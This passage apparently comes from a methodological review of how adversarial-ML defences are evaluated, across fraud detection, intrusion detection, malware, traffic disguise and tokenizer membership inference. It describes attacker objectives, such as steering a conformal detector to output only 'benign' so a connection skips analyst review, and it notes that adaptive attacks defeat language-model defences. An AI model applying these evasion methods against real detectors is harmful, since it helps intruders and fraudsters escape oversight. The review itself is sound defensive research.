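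Testing on equal numbers of normal and malicious records also inflates precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of normal records. If half the records are attacks, 99% of its alerts are correct. If only 0.17% of the records are attacks, the proportion of fraud in the anonymised card data that FraudBench uses, 13% of its alerts are correct. Atif and Ali balanced their data to make two networks comparable, and they advise readers to use their precision figures only for comparing models.

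For rare classes, PR-AUC or the share of attacks caught at a fixed, low false-alarm rate is more informative, if the test data contain a realistic share of attacks. Only four papers in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues added the F1 score or the ROC curve to the usual success rates. One measured success by the money the bank lost, which is closer to what a lender wants to know.

### The list applied to two papers

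Zeng and colleagues compare three defences in FraudBench. In the September 2026 paper on intrusion detection, Li proposes two defences and tests them with several attacks.

| What to look for | Zeng and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the neural network; role of the defence not stated | Can query the model's scores but doesn't know the threshold |
| Constraints and control | Written rules and a mask of frozen fields | Fields sorted by who controls them; no claim that matching packets exist |
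| Objective aimed at the defence | None | Targets the score that the defence uses |
| Failed attempts | None reported | Attacks through a stand-in model, which had little effect |
| Budgets | ε of 0.1, ten iterations | ε of 0.15 or 0.30 before repair, 20 candidates per record |
| Evidence of strength | Large effect on the undefended network for loans, small for IEEE-CIS | Overturns about 80% of correct decisions |
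| Rare classes | PR-AUC | Separate results for each class |
| Code | Public | Promised on acceptance |

### FraudBench's comparison of defences

Zeng and colleagues ran CAPGD against every defence without redesigning it for any of them. The attack respected the constraints and the frozen fields on every dataset except the anonymised cards, which have no meaningful rules. The table gives PR-AUC under attack, and its last column gives the approximate score of a random ranking.

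| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised cards | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 | 0.002 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.200 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 | 0.006 |

Adversarial training has the best score on the three datasets with constraints, but only the loan result is a large improvement over a model that the attack clearly broke. On IEEE-CIS, the attack lowered the undefended network's score only from 0.433 to 0.412. The adversarially trained network scored 0.453 under attack, which is higher than the undefended network's score without an attack. The adversarially trained network may be slightly better at finding fraud, or the difference may be chance, since the scores vary by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs.

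Clipping made the score worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. The attack may have exploited the clipping, or clipping may have removed useful information, such as the size of unusually large payments. The clipped models' scores without an attack would distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include them. It also leaves out the number of valid flips, which Zeng and colleagues themselves recommend reporting. The score on the loan data can barely fall further, so only that number could show whether clipping stopped any attacks there.

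The ensemble's results are the hardest to interpret. The ensemble includes XGBoost, which has no gradients, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they ran a gradient attack on it. On IEEE-CIS, the attack barely affected the neural network alone, but it made an ensemble of that type of network and two other models rank worse than random. One possible explanation is that the attack could change fields on the ensemble that it couldn't change on the network. Until someone checks this, the ensemble's column isn't comparable with the others.

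For the anonymised cards, the ensemble's apparent lead rests on about ten frauds per test set.

### Li's missing attacker

Li's detector uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels for each network connection instead of a single label. For each record in a held-out sample, the program computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It then picks a threshold q so that about 95% of these scores are no higher than q. For a new record, it returns every label whose score is at most q. As long as new traffic resembles the held-out sample, the coverage, or the percentage of sets that contain the correct label, is at least 95%.

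Attackers change traffic so that it no longer resembles the sample. On one dataset, CIC-IDS-2018, even random changes to the fields an attacker controls cut the coverage to 39%. Li's first defence computes the threshold from traffic with the same kind of changes. This restored the coverage to 95%, but the average prediction set then contained 4.2 of the five possible labels, which gives an analyst almost no information.

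Li then tested this defence with a stronger attack, which tries 20 random changes to each record and keeps the one that gives the correct label the worst score. Coverage fell to about 87% with one language model and to between 76% and 79% with another. Earlier attacks, which chose their changes using a stand-in model, had left coverage near 95%. Li reports these failed attacks and explains that they are not evidence about stronger attackers, as a paper should. Twenty candidates is still a very small search, so coverage could fall further with a larger one.

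Li also says that an attacker who uses the model's gradients and one who knows the threshold q both remain untested. Knowing q would help little in pushing the correct label out of the set, because that requires raising the label's score above q, and the tested attack already raises the score as far as it can.

But an intruder wants more than that. Li's system sends a connection to a human analyst unless its set has exactly one label, so the intruder wants a set that contains only "benign":

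$$s(x', \text{benign}) \le q < s(x', k) \quad\text{for every other label } k.$$

An attacker with this objective needs q, or a good estimate of it, to know when an attack has succeeded. Coverage doesn't measure these successes, because it also falls when a set contains two wrong labels, and such a set still goes to an analyst. A better test would count the altered attacks that are given "benign" as their only label.

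The second defence doesn't need this test because it removes every field that the attacker can change and every field computed from one. Li proves that no attack within the threat model can then alter the output, even if the attacker knows the threshold. Removing these fields lowers the model's accuracy on unaltered traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points.

The proof depends on a correct list of the fields that the attacker can't influence. Li's program finds computed fields by altering fields at random and recording which others change, so it can miss a dependence that those alterations don't trigger. In the experiment, five fields remained on the list: the duration of the connection and four measurements of the packets coming back. A real attacker may be able to influence these, since pausing between packets makes the connection last longer and requesting a different page may change how many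 packets the server returns.

### Malware has to keep working

The list also applies outside tabular data. *The Attacker Moves Second*, for example, reports that language model defences that looked strong in static tests failed in adaptive ones. Fields differ mainly in what makes an altered input real and what limits the attacker.

An altered malicious program must still run and do its damage. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors and found that none compared the calls an app makes to the Android system before and after the change. Many checked only that the altered app could be rebuilt and installed, or that it started. An app can pass these checks but no longer steal anything, because malicious code often runs in the background with no visible effect. Scano and colleagues conclude that earlier papers overestimated their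 success rates.

They also criticise the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which adds code from harmless apps. The added code brings so many other components with it that the app often can't be rebuilt. Another tool inserted a web address into a part of the code that can't hold text, which broke the app.

*DroidBreaker* runs the original and altered apps and compares their logs and system calls. This is a much better test, though it covers only what the apps do during the run. Five of the ten earlier attacks have public code, but none has public code for its functionality test, so readers can't check which altered apps worked. Scano and colleagues released the code for both their attack and its functionality test. Their attack roughly halved the number of commercial scanners that detected the malware.

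Papers on Windows malware can have the same weakness. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* counts an altered file as functional if it passes structural checks, such as having an intact list of imported functions. Between 87% and 96% of the files passed each check, and the paper reports an overall attack success rate of 24.9%. But a file can pass these checks and still crash. If some of the files that passed no longer work, the real success rate is lower and the defence is better than it appears.

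### Packets have to be sendable

Intrusion detectors usually read summaries of connections, but an attacker can only send packets. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) changes the summaries directly. Compared with older attacks, it lowered the AUC of two published detectors of adversarial examples by up to 0.267 and 0.534. These detectors are therefore less reliable than their original tests suggested, but the results don't show whether anyone could send traffic that would produce the changed summaries.

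Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, show that an attack computed on numerical features can lose most of its effect when converted into real packets. Their attack changed only the time between packets. To save the result as real packets, they had to round the times to whole microseconds and keep them in order. When the intrusion detector read the saved packets, its scores returned almost to those of the original malicious traffic.

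They also built two detectors for this attack. The first caught 99.7% of the altered samples and raised two false alarms on 39,058 clean ones, but those altered samples existed only in the computer's memory and had not yet been converted to packets. The second caught 98.6% of the samples after conversion, but by then most of them probably no longer fooled the intrusion detector.

The threat model limits these results further. Both detectors use only timing, the one thing this attack changes, and Bunzel and Siwakoti assume the attacker doesn't know about the detectors. They acknowledge that an attacker who changed other fields, or optimised against the detectors, could do better. Some failures also don't show in the overall figures. For one smart light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of the altered port scans.

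*NetGuise* (2026), which disguises one application's traffic as another's, includes a test in which all 411 altered packets in a recording went through a real network stack without errors. A stronger test in the paper measures how well the traffic evades the classifier after crossing a test network. A censor could still notice a mismatch in traffic that passes both tests, because the disguise changes the sizes and timing of the packets but leaves the original application's encryption settings visible.

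### Images and the perturbation budget

In image papers, the perturbation budget is a proxy for what people can perceive, so readers can spend less time on feasibility and more on the attack's objective and search.

In tabular data, a small distance from the original record doesn't guarantee that an altered record is possible or that its meaning is unchanged. Even so, 34 of the 53 papers in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues used such a distance in the attack's objective. Twelve reported the distances of their adversarial examples without discussing what those distances meant for plausibility.

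A defence's own tests can be unreliable even when the budget is clear. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that a leading defence against attacks that query a model's scores was vulnerable to attackers who adapted to it. The paper proposes a replacement and reports that it holds up in the worst adaptive cases it tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That test deserves as much scrutiny as the earlier defence's tests.

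### In privacy, the attacker changes the measurement

A privacy attacker tries to learn something, such as whether a company trained its system on a certain website, often without altering any input. There may therefore be no perturbation budget and no feasibility to check, and the attacker adapts to a defence by looking for different evidence or training a new model.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, studied tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces (tokens) for a language model. A tokenizer learns its list of tokens from training text, and a rare string gets its own token only if it occurs often enough there. A website that uses many of these rare tokens was therefore probably part of the training text. The attack's AUC is the chance that it scores a random website from the training text higher than a random one from outside it, so 0.5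 is no better than guessing.

One defence, which deletes the most revealing tokens, is weaker against an attacker who adapts to it. Its protection appeared almost complete against the original attack, whose score fell to 0.548. The score rose to 0.653 when the attacker reweighted the same measurements for the defended tokenizer, and to 0.694 with a different measurement. Without the deleted tokens, a website's unusual words break into smaller pieces, and this splitting also leaves a trace.

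A second defence, which limits how much each website can contribute, failed for another reason. The attack scored 0.523 on a tokenizer with 12,000 tokens but 0.725 on one with 200,000, the size that Jain and colleagues treat as realistic for production. Testing only the smaller tokenizer would have made the defence look successful.

The choice of metric also affects which attack looks strongest. With 80,000 tokens and no defence, the new attack had a higher AUC than the best earlier one, 0.750 against 0.693. But when each attack was limited to wrongly flagging 1% of the websites outside the training text, the new one identified 23.5% of the websites in the training text and the older one 26.8%. Because the ranking depends on the metric, anyone evaluating a defence should run both attacks.

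*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026) tests a defence that hides which smart device is sending traffic. It begins with a static test, using an attacker trained only on undisguised traffic. For the main test, it trains a new attacker on both undisguised traffic and traffic disguised by the same defence. Another attacker keeps learning as more disguised traffic arrives. Some attackers can also read addresses and port numbers, which the defence is not meant to hide. A defence could pass the test on packet sizes and timing and still fail against these attackers, because addresses and port numbers may be enough to identify the device.
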